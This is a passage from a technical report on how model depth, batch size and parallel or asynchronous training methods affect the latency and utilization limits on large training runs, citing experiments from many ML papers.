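An older analysis suggests that depth should grow much more slowly with model size. Levine and colleagues argued in *The Depth-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020) that extra layers help a Transformer greatly only up to a depth that depends on the logarithm of its width. Beyond that depth, extra width helps at least as much. They tested this on networks with 6 to 48 layers and fitted a rule for the best combination of depth and width. According to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), the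 rule gives 80 layers for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 96. For a trillion parameters, Levine and colleagues recommended a width of 30,000, which implies a little over 90 layers.

The most favourable result comes from outside language modelling. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) found that, for networks that classify particle-physics data, the best ratio of width to depth grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. The ratio grows at the same rate when a developer adds width and keeps the depth fixed.

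The table extends each rule to two models, one at the H100's utilization limit and one at the latency wall. The rows for a fixed ratio and a constant depth start from GPT-3, which has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters.

| Rule | Layers at 13 trillion parameters | Layers at 400 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of width to depth | about 400 | about 1,260 |
| Fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' models | about 310 | about 770 |
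| Levine and colleagues | about 115 | about 145 |
| Constant depth | 96 | 96 |

If Levine and colleagues are right, Epoch AI's model is close to the best depth with 120 layers and loses almost no performance by not being deeper. If the best ratio of width to depth is fixed, the same model has less than a tenth of the layers it should have. But Levine and colleagues' rule is based on small networks, and the particle-physics result may not apply to language.

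### The cost in loss

Depth strongly affects the limits, so a shallow shape can be worthwhile even if it isn't the best one. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared language models with nearly the same number of parameters but different shapes, and concluded that shape matters little within a wide range. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

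Offsetting the three percent penalty would take roughly 80 percent more compute, based on the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted in their study of DiLoCo. But cutting the depth to an eighth raises both limits 64-fold. If the penalty were the same for very large models, the higher limits would far outweigh the extra compute for a developer at the limit. A developer whose run is well below the limit would use 80 percent more compute for no benefit.

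Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, give more recent figures. They trained 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters, including these five with about 3 billion:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,840 | 3.2 billion | 2.553 |
| 24 | 3,072 | 3.0 billion | 2.534 |
| 40 | 2,432 | 3.1 billion | 2.519 |
| 56 | 2,176 | 3.0 billion | 2.585 |
| 72 | 1,792 | 3.0 billion | 2.681 |

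Going from 40 layers to 16 raised the loss by 1.3 percent, which would take about 30 percent more compute to offset. The same change would also raise the limits about sixfold. In the models with about 1 billion parameters, the loss similarly rose from 2.821 with 24 layers to 2.847 with 12.

Fahim and Karim go further, concluding that many large models are several times too deep. They attribute this to gradients shrinking as they pass back through the layers, so that the lowest layers barely learn. In their experiments, the deepest models did worst. At 7 billion parameters, a 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.298 for a 32-layer model.

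This evidence is weak. The researchers trained each model only once and used the same learning rate for every shape, which may have suited the deep models poorly. They also left out the usual techniques for stabilizing very deep networks. Their rule of thumb puts the critical depth for the 40-layer model in the table at about 19 layers, yet that model had the lowest loss in its group. They derived the exponent for how the best depth grows with compute from constants published by Kaplan and colleagues, rather than measuring it.

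*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a more careful experiment. The researchers trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens and adjusted the learning rate and initial weights to its shape. For a given amount of compute, the deeper models had a lower loss. The models ranked in the same order by loss on other collections of web text.

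When McLeish and colleagues compared models by GPU-hours instead of FLOP, the wider ones did better because they ran faster on the same hardware. They warn that this is probably due to their set-up. They used tensor parallelism to split layers across GPUs, but did not use pipeline parallelism, which makes deep models easier to spread across GPUs. The particle-physics study also found that a model shallower than the best shape can take fewer GPU-hours for the same FLOP. Neither result comes from a run close to a latency limit, but they show that developers already face a milder form of the same trade-off.

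The studies thus disagree about whether today's models are too deep or too shallow. They agree more closely on how much moderate changes in shape raise the loss, which is a percent or two in the experiments by Fahim and Karim. But all of these models are tiny compared with one at either limit, so the effect of going from 40 layers to 16 in a 3-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for the effect of going from 770 to 120 in a model 100,000 times as large.

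### Loss and reasoning

Shallow models may be worse at reasoning than deeper models with the same loss. Tay and colleagues reported in *Scale Efficiently* (2021) that a model's shape hardly affected its pre-training loss but strongly affected its performance on tasks after fine-tuning.

McLeish and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and everyday situations. Among three models with about a billion parameters and about the same compute, accuracy rose as depth increased from 8 to 18 to 36 layers. This agrees with their results for loss, so it doesn't show a separate effect on reasoning.

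Experiments with mathematics provide more direct evidence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that models trained on mathematics problems did best when their width was only about five times their number of layers. The best ratio for language models was at least ten times as high. For the same number of parameters, a model with one-tenth the ratio has about 4.6 times as many layers, which would lower the latency wall by a factor of more than 20.

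Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) when they trained small models on artificial school-style word problems. A 20-layer model with a width of 576 did better than a 4-layer model with a width of 1,920, although the shallower model had about twice as many parameters. However, four layers is very few. Petty and colleagues (2024) tested how well models with up to 374 million parameters combine familiar words and phrases in new ways. Deeper models did better even after allowing for their lower loss, but the benefit of each extra layer diminished quickly.

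### Whether large models use all their layers

If many layers in a deep model contribute little, a developer could remove some without losing much performance. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. It found that layers in the second half of the stack contributed much less than those in the first half, and that skipping them had little effect on how the models processed later tokens.

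They also gave the models problems that require several steps and found no sign that harder problems used more layers. When they compared a shallow model with a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, such as the two models' middle layers. The deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers in smaller adjustments, rather than add new kinds of computation at the end.

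This could mean that wide, shallow models would do nearly as well, or that developers train deep models badly. *Don't Be Lazy* (Dey et al., 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. When developers add layers, they normally have to retune the learning rate, and even then each layer may learn only small, almost linear changes. The paper's method, CompleteP, scales down each layer's output in proportion to the number of layers and adjusts the training settings to match. The same learning rate then works at different depths, and all layers can learn more complicated functions.

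In models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP saved 12 to 34 percent of the compute compared with earlier methods, with the largest savings in very deep models. This suggests that at least part of the disadvantage of deep models in Fahim and Karim's experiments came from the training settings. Better training of deep models also means that developers lose more by giving up depth. But Dey and colleagues found that a wider range of shapes comes close to the best efficiency with CompleteP, which gives developers more freedom to choose a shape that suits their hardware.

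### Running parts of the model side by side

A developer can also keep the same number of layers but let some of their parts work at the same time. In an ordinary Transformer layer, the feedforward block processes the result of the attention block. If x is the vector that enters the layer, the output is

x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)).

The feedforward block therefore has to wait for attention to finish. In PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, Google gave both blocks the same input:

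x + attention(x) + feedforward(x).

The chips can then combine the first matrix multiplications of both blocks into one, and do the same with the last ones. Google's researchers reported that this made training about 15 percent faster. The change made the model slightly worse at 8 billion parameters but not at 62 billion, so they expected no loss of quality at full size.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph already assume this design, so it doesn't raise their latency wall of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP any further.

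The same idea works to some extent across layers. In *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* (2025), Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues ran pairs of neighbouring layers in trained models in parallel. If the input is x and the two layers compute f and g, the original output is x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)), and the parallel output is x + f(x) + g(x). The difference is small if the first layer changes x only a little, which is often the case in the middle of a deep model. Without retraining, Llama 2 7B generated text about 1.2 times as fast, and its average accuracy fell by about 1.5 percent.

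The researchers could not pair all the layers without damaging the model more. A model trained with paired layers from the start might adapt to them, and pairing every layer would raise the latency wall another fourfold. But their experiment doesn't show whether such a model would learn as well as an ordinary one.

Muru Zhang, Mayank Mishra and colleagues trained models from scratch with a related design, *Ladder-Residual* (2025). With ordinary tensor parallelism, each block has to wait until the chips have added up their partial results from the previous block. In Ladder-Residual, each block starts immediately from the vector as it stood before the previous block's results were added, while the chips combine those results in the background. Each block's contribution therefore arrives one block late.

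A 70-billion-parameter model with this design generated text 29 percent faster on eight GPUs. When trained from scratch, 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models with the design performed about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers also converted part of Llama 3.1 8B to the design and retrained it on 3 billion tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

For training near the latency wall, Ladder-Residual would at best hide the whole time allowance for the network. Each multiplication would then take 4.5 microseconds instead of 9, which would raise the wall fourfold. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Ladder-Residual hides only the exchange of partial results at the end of a block. The largest runs are most efficient when each weight matrix is split along both its height and its width, which requires chips to exchange partial results inside the block as well.

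A more radical design removes most of the stack. Wang, Wei and Li (2025), in *TeamFormer*, arranged the layers in separate branches that all receive the same input, and combined the branches' outputs at the end. They tested this on small image classifiers with 12 or 24 layers in total. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, the 12-layer versions had the following accuracy:

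| Arrangement of 12 layers | Layers in a row | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary stack | 12 | 88.5 |
| 2 branches | 6 | 88.8 |
| 3 branches | 4 | 88.4 |
| 4 branches | 3 | 88.6 |
| 6 branches | 2 | 85.9 |
| 12 branches | 1 | 78.4 |

Three layers in a row were enough to match the ordinary model, but a single layer was much worse, however many copies ran in parallel. The ordinary 24-layer model scored 86.9, lower than the 12-layer one, so extra depth may not help much on this task even in ordinary models.

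With six branches on six GPUs, TeamFormer classified 10,000 images in 876 milliseconds, 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary model on one GPU, which took 1,573 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues' headline speedup of 3.3 times compares TeamFormer with the ordinary model divided among several GPUs by a program called FairScale. That setup was slower than running the ordinary model on one GPU.

These times are for running a finished model. In training, the published algorithm updates the weights several times for each batch, first with one branch active, then with two, and so on. Four branches of three layers therefore need four updates in a row, each through three layers, so the sequence of computations is at least as long as in the 12-layer model. TeamFormer would shorten training only if its branches could be trained at the same time. Wang and colleagues did not test it on language.

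### Problems that need many steps

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that shallow models cannot do everything deep ones can. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone makes a thousand swaps, each between two of the cups. To find where each cup ends up, a person would follow the swaps one by one. A model that reads the whole list of swaps at once and answers immediately can perform only as many successive operations as its layers allow.

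The model can shorten a sequence of 1,000 swaps by combining the first and second into one rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on, all at the same time. This leaves 500 rearrangements after one round, 250 after two, and only one after ten. The required depth therefore still grows with the number of swaps, but only logarithmically.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal studied Transformers with a fixed number of layers whose numbers have only slightly more digits for longer inputs. They proved that circuits of constant depth can do everything such a Transformer does in one pass. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that these circuits cannot solve the cup problem for lists of every length. If they are right, these Transformers cannot solve it in one pass either, and making them wider does not help unless the width grows extremely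 fast with the length of the list.

Merrill and Sabharwal later showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a model can do this kind of tracking if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In their experiments, the depth models needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory.

Other problems seem to have no shortcut, such as predicting the result of an arbitrary computer program. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls these problems inherently serial, and counts many physical simulations and some forms of mathematical reasoning and planning among them. It argues that progress on these problems requires more computation in sequence, no matter how much is done in parallel.

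These results are of limited use in choosing between 120 layers and 770, because they describe what happens as the input grows without limit. Both models have a fixed depth, so both eventually fail. If a problem can be solved by repeated pairing, each extra round doubles the length of input the model can handle, and 120 layers are enough for many rounds. If a problem has no shortcut, the deeper model can take about six times as many steps in one pass, which helps only with problems in a narrow range of difficulty. The deeper model also has to learn to use its layers this way, and Csordás and colleagues found little evidence that current models do.

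### Writing down the missing steps

A model can get around the limit of a single pass by writing out its reasoning. It runs through all its layers again for each new token and can use what it has already written. In the cup problem, it could write down the order of the cups after every swap. It would then need only enough layers for one swap at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal analysed this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). The model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but it can solve the cup problem if the number grows in proportion to the length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as some fixed power of that length. Depth then no longer limits what the model can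 compute in principle, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right steps.

Written reasoning lengthens the serial chain when the model generates text, but not in pre-training, where the text already exists. A 120-layer model can generate at most about 460 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take at least about 22 seconds. With 770 layers, they would take at least about 140 seconds.

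The shallow model can therefore write about six tokens in the time the deep model writes one, with the computation passing through the same number of layers in both. But if the two models have the same number of parameters, the shallow one does six times as much arithmetic. It also passes less information between steps. Each layer passes the next a vector of many thousands of numbers, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Later tokens can use some of the vectors computed for earlier ones, but each layer has access only to those from the layers below it. The top layer's output can reach the bottom layers only through the written token.

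In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its reasoning during training too, so the time per token again limits the number of updates. A shallower model finishes each attempt sooner if it needs the same number of tokens, but takes just as long as before if it needs six times as many to make up for its missing layers.

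## Computing a model's layers at the same time

To keep a model deep, a developer can try to compute its layers at the same time instead of one after another. Pipeline parallelism does not do this, because its stages work simultaneously only on different tokens, and better schedules can only reduce or remove the stages' idle time. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, removed the idle time by postponing the computation of weight gradients. With similar memory use, their schedules processed up to 23 percent more data per second than 1F1B, a common schedule in which each stage alternates between forward and backward passes.

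Each update is the same as under any other synchronous schedule, so the model learns just as well. But a token in a 120-layer model still needs 480 multiplications in a row. Shortening this chain requires a layer to start before its final input is ready, learn without waiting for the gradient from the layer above, or use outdated weights.

### Treating depth as time

Each layer of a Transformer adds something to the vector it receives:

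Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + h × Fₙ(Xₙ),

where Xₙ is the input of layer n, Fₙ is what the layer computes, and h is 1 in an ordinary model. A simulation of a moving object works the same way, with h as the length of a time step. Mathematicians have methods for computing many moments of such a simulation at once. Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers*, applied one of them, called multigrid reduction in time, to the layers of Transformers.

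The developer first divides the layers into groups and gives each group a guess of the vector it will receive. In its simplest form, one round then works as follows:

1. All groups run their layers at the same time, starting from their guesses.
2. A coarse pass goes through the groups in order, using a single layer with a larger h in place of each group. This is quick but inaccurate.
3. The difference between the two results corrects the guess for the next group:

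next guess = coarse(new guess) + group(old guess) − coarse(old guess).

Suppose a model has four layers, each of which adds 10 percent to a number. An input of 1 becomes 1.21 after two layers and 1.4641 after four. If the layers form two groups, the coarse pass adds 20 percent per group. The second group's input isn't available yet, so both groups start from 1 and calculate 1.21 in the first round. The estimate of the second group's input becomes 1.2 + 1.21 − 1.2 = 1.21, which is exact. The coarse pass turns 1.21 into 1.452, so the estimate of the final output becomes 1.452 + 1.21 − 1.2 = 1.462, close to the correct 1.4641. In the second round, the second group starts from 1.21 and calculates the exact output.

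The first group starts from the true input, so the second group's input is exact after one round, the third group's after two, and so on. With 16 groups, 16 rounds would give the exact result, but they would take longer than running the layers in order. The method saves time only if a few rounds give a result close enough to the exact one.

### Counting the operations for 128 layers

For example, a model might have 128 layers in 16 groups of eight. In each round, the groups run at the same time, each computing its eight layers in sequence, and the coarse pass then runs 16 more, so two rounds take 48 layer computations in sequence. The backward pass uses the vectors inside each group, so the groups must run once more from the corrected guesses, which adds another eight. The forward pass therefore takes 56 layer computations in sequence instead of 128. The chips compute 3 × 128 + 2 × 16 = 416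 layers in total, or 3.25 times as many as usual.

The same method works for the backward pass, where gradients move down through the layers. Jiang and colleagues found that one round is often enough, because training is less sensitive to errors in the gradient than to errors in the loss. With one round, the backward chain has 8 + 16 + 8 = 32 layers. Both passes together have a chain of 88 layers instead of 256, which would raise the latency wall by a factor of about 8.5. Because the chips compute the weight gradients only once, the whole step takes about 2.1 times the usual arithmetic.

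At the latency wall, most chips would be idle anyway, so the extra arithmetic would matter little. A developer well below the wall would need twice as many chips for the same training. In very deep models, the developer could also divide the coarse pass into groups to shorten the chain further. Each additional level makes the result less exact unless the developer adds rounds.

### Layer-parallel training in practice

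Jiang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. The largest model whose learning they tracked was a 128-layer version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Its layers have about 900 million parameters at the stated width of 768. They trained it on four GPUs, with one round in each direction and groups of four layers. They also trained a 20-layer GPT-2, a 32-layer image classifier, a 12-layer translation model, and a 64-layer model that labels words by part of speech.

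The experiments with GPT-2 and the image classifier used the parallel method only for the backward pass and ran the forward pass one layer at a time. Even if the backward pass took no time, this would only halve the chain and raise the latency wall fourfold. The GPT-2 experiment also computed the first two and last two layers in order, because these layers amplified errors most as training went on. It used the parallel method for the 16 layers in between, with each layer's contribution scaled down to a sixteenth.

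The paper plots its speed-ups without listing the values. Small models sometimes ran more slowly on two GPUs than on one, because the extra rounds and messages took more time than the parallel work saved. Deeper models gained more, in tests of models with up to 1,024 very narrow layers. The researchers also trained a 64-layer GPT model on 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, dividing the GPUs between data parallelism and layer parallelism in different ways. A mixture was fastest at each GPU count, because too many replicas slowed the exchange of gradients. The experiment did not compare layer parallelism with a well-tuned pipeline or with tensor parallelism, which a developer of a large model would otherwise use.

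The word classifier reached the same accuracy as with ordinary training. In the other tasks, stopping after one or a few rounds eventually did harm. The BERT run kept pace with ordinary training at first, then fell behind and stopped improving. The error from stopping early is systematic, so it keeps pushing the weights the same way, whereas noise from random batches changes direction at each step and mostly averages out. The systematic error has little effect while the true gradient is large, but it matters more as the model improves and the gradient shrinks.

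Jiang and colleagues handle this by regularly checking whether the rounds still reduce the error. Every few hundred batches, the program doubles the number of rounds and divides the error remaining after the last round by the error after the round before. If the result is above 1, another round no longer helps, and the program either increases the number of rounds or switches to ordinary training. After the switch, the losses of the BERT, GPT-2 and image models stayed close to those of models trained the ordinary way from the start. After fine-tuning, the two BERT models had the same accuracy on two language tasks and differed by 1.2 percentage points on a third.

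The method therefore reduces quality only slightly, but it may save time for only part of a run. BERT had to switch to ordinary training after about 70,000 batches. At the reported batch size, it had seen about 500 million tokens by then, while 20 tokens per parameter would require 18 billion. GPT-2 had to switch after about 6,000 batches, or 1.6 billion tokens, a little over half of a compute-optimal run for its size. Even if the backward pass took no time before the switch, the whole compute-optimal run would finish only about 1.4 times as fast, which would raise the latency wall by a factor of 1.9.

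### Other iterative methods

Newton's method needs fewer rounds because it replaces each layer with a linear approximation around the current guess. Linear layers are easy to run in parallel because chips can combine them in pairs, like the swaps in the cup problem. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) lists a deep network's layers among the sequential computations where such methods could be useful.

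Combining the approximations takes a lot of arithmetic because they are large. For a vector of D numbers, each is a D × D matrix, and combining two takes about 2D³ FLOP. A Transformer layer of width D takes only about 24D² FLOP per token, not counting attention. At a width of 10,000, combining one pair would therefore take more than 800 times as much arithmetic as running a layer for one token. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes this amount of computation as prohibitive for large vectors and turns to approximations that need less.

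*Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler method for the backward pass. Because each layer adds its result to its input, the gradient can reach a lower layer by many paths, each of which may go through or skip any of the layers above. The method starts with the path that skips them all. Each round then sends the current estimates back through every layer at the same time and adds up the results, which includes paths through one more layer. If paths through many layers contribute little, a few rounds approximate the full gradient. The forward pass stays serial, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

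### Training signals that skip the layers above

A layer can learn from a substitute for the gradient from above that is available sooner. In 2017, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind proposed synthetic gradients, in which a small extra network next to each layer uses the layer's output to predict that gradient. The layer updates its weights immediately using the prediction, and the real gradient trains the small network when it arrives.

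Two years later, *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment* (Launay, Poli and Krzakala, 2019) said that methods that roughly approximate gradients had failed to scale past simple tasks such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

They worked on a method called direct feedback alignment. Ordinary training, or backpropagation, calculates the error signal for layer i from the layer above:

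δᵢ = (Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ δᵢ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aᵢ).

Here W contains the weights, f′(aᵢ) is the slope of the layer's nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Direct feedback alignment uses

δᵢ = (B e) ⊙ f′(aᵢ),

where e is the error at the model's output and B is a fixed matrix of random numbers. Every layer can calculate its signal as soon as the forward pass ends. It may seem surprising that a random matrix can teach a layer anything. During training, however, the model's own weights gradually adapt to the random ones, and the signals begin to point in roughly the same direction as the true gradients.

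Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, tested how well this method works for language models. They trained GPT-style models with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, the largest models anyone had trained with the method at the time. To give the method a good chance, they tuned its settings separately and sent the random signal to each Transformer layer as a whole, using backpropagation inside the layer.

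The models did much better than models in which only the top layer was trained. But their loss was always higher than with backpropagation for the same amount of compute, and the gap widened as compute grew. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 15 percent with backpropagation, but by only about 9 percent with direct feedback alignment. Backpropagation still gave a lower loss when the researchers assumed that direct feedback alignment needed only a third of the arithmetic.

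Filipovich and colleagues compared how well direct feedback alignment and backpropagation use compute, but a developer at the latency wall is short of time rather than compute. Their result is still discouraging. Direct feedback alignment lets layers be computed at the same time only in the backward pass, so it can raise the wall at most fourfold. On their fitted curve, using four times the compute lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and the model falls further behind one trained with backpropagation.

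Some related methods come much closer to backpropagation's accuracy. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), Weight Mirror trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, to an error rate of 23.4 percent on the ImageNet dataset, compared with 22.9 percent for backpropagation. It gets this close by learning feedback weights that match the model's own, but it still sends the error signal back one layer at a time, so it does not shorten the chain of sequential steps.

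### Blocks that learn to remove noise

More recent methods also remove the need to run the forward pass one layer at a time. They use an idea from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. During training, the model doesn't have to go through these steps in order, because the developer can add any amount of noise to a real image and train the model to recover the original.

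*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) uses the same trick to train the layers of an image classifier separately. Each layer receives the image and a noisy version of the correct label, and learns to predict the label. Because the developer produces the noisy label directly, the layer doesn't need the output of the layer below or a gradient from the layer above. The layers run in order only after training, when each one cleans up the label it receives from the one before. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods that don't use backpropagation, but only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the only datasets it tested.

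Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, extended the idea to Transformers, including language models. They divide the layers into blocks and assign each block a range of noise. If y is the target, such as a representation of the next word, the block receives the ordinary input together with

z = y + σ × random noise,

where σ lies in the block's range, and learns to recover y. Medium amounts of noise are the hardest to remove, so the blocks that handle them get narrower ranges. Within each block, training uses ordinary backpropagation.

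The researchers trained the blocks independently to save memory, since a chip that trains one block doesn't have to store the results of the others. A developer could also use this independence to train all the blocks at once on different chips. If a model's 120 layers were split into four blocks, each training step would run through 30 layers in sequence instead of 120. If the number of steps stayed the same, the latency wall would rise 16-fold.

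Shing and colleagues report that the method matched end-to-end training on image classifiers, image generators and several kinds of language model. This is more promising than the results for direct feedback alignment, which fell further behind as compute grew, but a method that matches end-to-end training at one size may not do so at another. The design also gives a reason to expect worse results in large models. In an ordinary Transformer, lower layers can pass on anything that helps the upper ones. In DiffusionBlocks, each block passes on only an improved guess of the answer, and the next block has to work out the rest from the original input. A deep model trained this way may therefore have some of the weaknesses of a shallow one.

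### Pipelines that don't wait

The third approach keeps each token's path through the layers but starts the next batch before the previous update is complete. PipeDream, a 2019 system, did this for pipelines. Each stage updates its weights as soon as the gradient from one microbatch returns, without waiting for the rest of the batch, and then continues with the next microbatch. This leaves no bubble in the pipeline, but by the time a gradient returns, the stage has already changed the weights used to compute it.

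How much they have changed depends on the stage. With P stages and an update after every microbatch, the staleness at stage i is

P − i.

The last stage always works with current weights, but the first stage is three updates behind in a four-stage pipeline, 31 behind in a 32-stage one, and 119 behind if each layer of a 120-layer model is its own stage. PipeDream keeps a copy of the old weights for every microbatch in progress, so that the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass. The gradient is then correct for the old weights, but the stage applies it to the new ones.

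With a staleness of s, about s + 1 batches can be in progress at once, so updates can happen s + 1 times as often. A staleness of 1 would therefore raise the limits on training compute fourfold, and a staleness of 7 would raise them 64-fold, but only if the updates remain as useful as before.

In the original form of PipeDream, they do not. Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization*, trained a language model with 134 million parameters in eight stages. After 50,000 steps on a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 99.5, compared with 30.6 for a synchronous pipeline. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

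Their remedy was to compute the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, in the direction they have been moving. If that direction is steady, this is closer to where the weights will be when the gradient arrives. An existing optimizer, NAdam, does this if the developer sets its momentum to 0.99, so that each update depends mostly on past gradients. This lowered the perplexity to 27.7, below that of the synchronous pipeline. A model with 1 billion parameters in eight stages also did better than its synchronous counterpart. Part of this advantage may come from the optimizer, since the synchronous models used AdamW.

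In *AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the same group also let replicas train without waiting for each other, as in the DiLoCo experiments. The replicas average only 5 percent of their weights at a time. Each average is out of date by the time it arrives, so each replica corrects it by how far its own weights have typically moved in the meantime. The group reports that this method matched fully synchronous training in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

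### When the number of stages grows

Eight stages are few for a very large model. When Ajanthan and colleagues added layers to reach 24 stages, the asynchronous model did slightly worse than the synchronous one. It still trained much faster, because going from 4 to 24 stages slowed the synchronous pipeline by a factor of 8.5 and the asynchronous one by a factor of only 2.5. However, their synchronous pipeline had only four microbatches, so its bubble was unusually large.

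In *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, Jung, Shin and Lee (2026) found a larger effect. When they divided a model with 95 million parameters into more stages without otherwise changing it, standard asynchronous training needed up to 5.8 times as many steps to reach the same loss. When they added a stage for each new layer, larger models trained with the older methods had a higher final loss than smaller ones.

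Jung and colleagues trace the problem to Adam's weakness in diagonal valleys, which came up in the discussion of optimizers. The weights swing from one side of the valley to the other, so a gradient that is a few updates old may point the wrong way. They rotate the coordinates to line up with the valley, much as SOAP does. With 32 stages, their method needed 1.27 times as many steps as training without staleness, compared with 4.24 times for the best older method.

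If updates really came 32 times as often, training would still be much faster despite needing 27 percent more of them. In the largest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, the rotation reduced the number of steps by 82 percent compared with other asynchronous methods. That result doesn't show how many steps the model would have needed with synchronous training.

### Keeping the delay to one update

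PipeDream-2BW, a later version of PipeDream, avoids the growth in staleness. Each stage collects the gradients from every microbatch in a batch before it updates its weights. If a batch has at least P − 1 microbatches, every stage is exactly one update behind, however many stages there are.

Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, tested what this delay does to ten optimizers. They also tried a correction. By the time a gradient arrives, the optimizer has already made an update without it. The correction takes that outdated update back and replaces it with the right one, in addition to the normal update:

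new weights = weights − 2 × latest update + previous update.

The table shows the loss for three of the optimizers on a dense model with 360 million parameters, and for Muon on a sparse model with 10 billion.

| Model and optimizer | No delay | One-step delay | Delay with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million, AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |
| 360 million, SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 2.590 |
| 360 million, Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
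| 10 billion, Muon | 1.906 | 1.911 | 1.906 |

The harm was severe with AdamW but small with Muon, even when Muon was used without the correction. Zmushko and colleagues found that higher momentum reduced the harm across optimizers, which fits the earlier success with NAdam. In a sparse model with 2 billion parameters, the gap did not grow when they extended training from 50 billion to 200 billion tokens.

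The 10-billion-parameter model, also trained on 200 billion tokens, is the strongest evidence for any method of this kind. With the same settings, it reached the same loss as with synchronous training and performed equally well on other tests. In the two-weight valley, a delay of one update halved the largest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent, which would have cancelled the benefit, but with Muon the researchers did not have to lower the learning rate.

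A constant delay also worked better than one that grows with the number of stages, as in the original PipeDream schedule. With that schedule, Muon and the correction matched synchronous training in a 135-million-parameter model with four stages, but with 16 stages the loss was more than 0.03 higher.

A delay of one update can raise the limits on training compute only fourfold. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation, an efficient synchronous pipeline needs about two microbatches per stage in each step. PipeDream-2BW needs about one, so a step can take half as long. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the utilization limit for H100s would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Zmushko and colleagues estimated the speedup from a model of the pipeline bubble, and their main results concern loss.

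Developers also can't assume that this gain multiplies with the gain from larger batches. Zmushko and colleagues found that the harm from old gradients nearly disappeared with small batches and became large with very large ones. A developer using small batches doesn't need asynchronous updates to save steps, because they could enlarge the batch instead. The 10-billion-parameter run is a fairer test because its batches of 4 million tokens were slightly larger than the 3.6 million that Zhang and colleagues' law gives as the critical size for 200 billion tokens. But that law comes from dense models trained without Muon, so the critical size for this run may have been much larger.

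## Batch sizes and depths in published large training runs

Most of the experiments on larger batches and shallower models used networks with a few billion parameters at most. Developers of much larger models also have to choose a batch size and a depth, and some of them publish their choices. If the hardware and the length of the run stay the same, both limits from the 2024 calculation are proportional to

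(batch size / layers)² / sparsity factor.

Inserting a published model into this rule shows how far developers have already moved the limits.

The 2024 baseline has 100 layers and a batch size of 4 million tokens, or 40,000 tokens per layer. The baseline is much like GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch size of 2²² (4.2 million) tokens for GPT-3 and give the same figure for Falcon-180B, from 2023.

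### Two sparse models from DeepSeek

Batches have since become much larger. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two sparse successors, Flash and Pro. Flash has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them for each token, and trained on 32 trillion tokens. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens.

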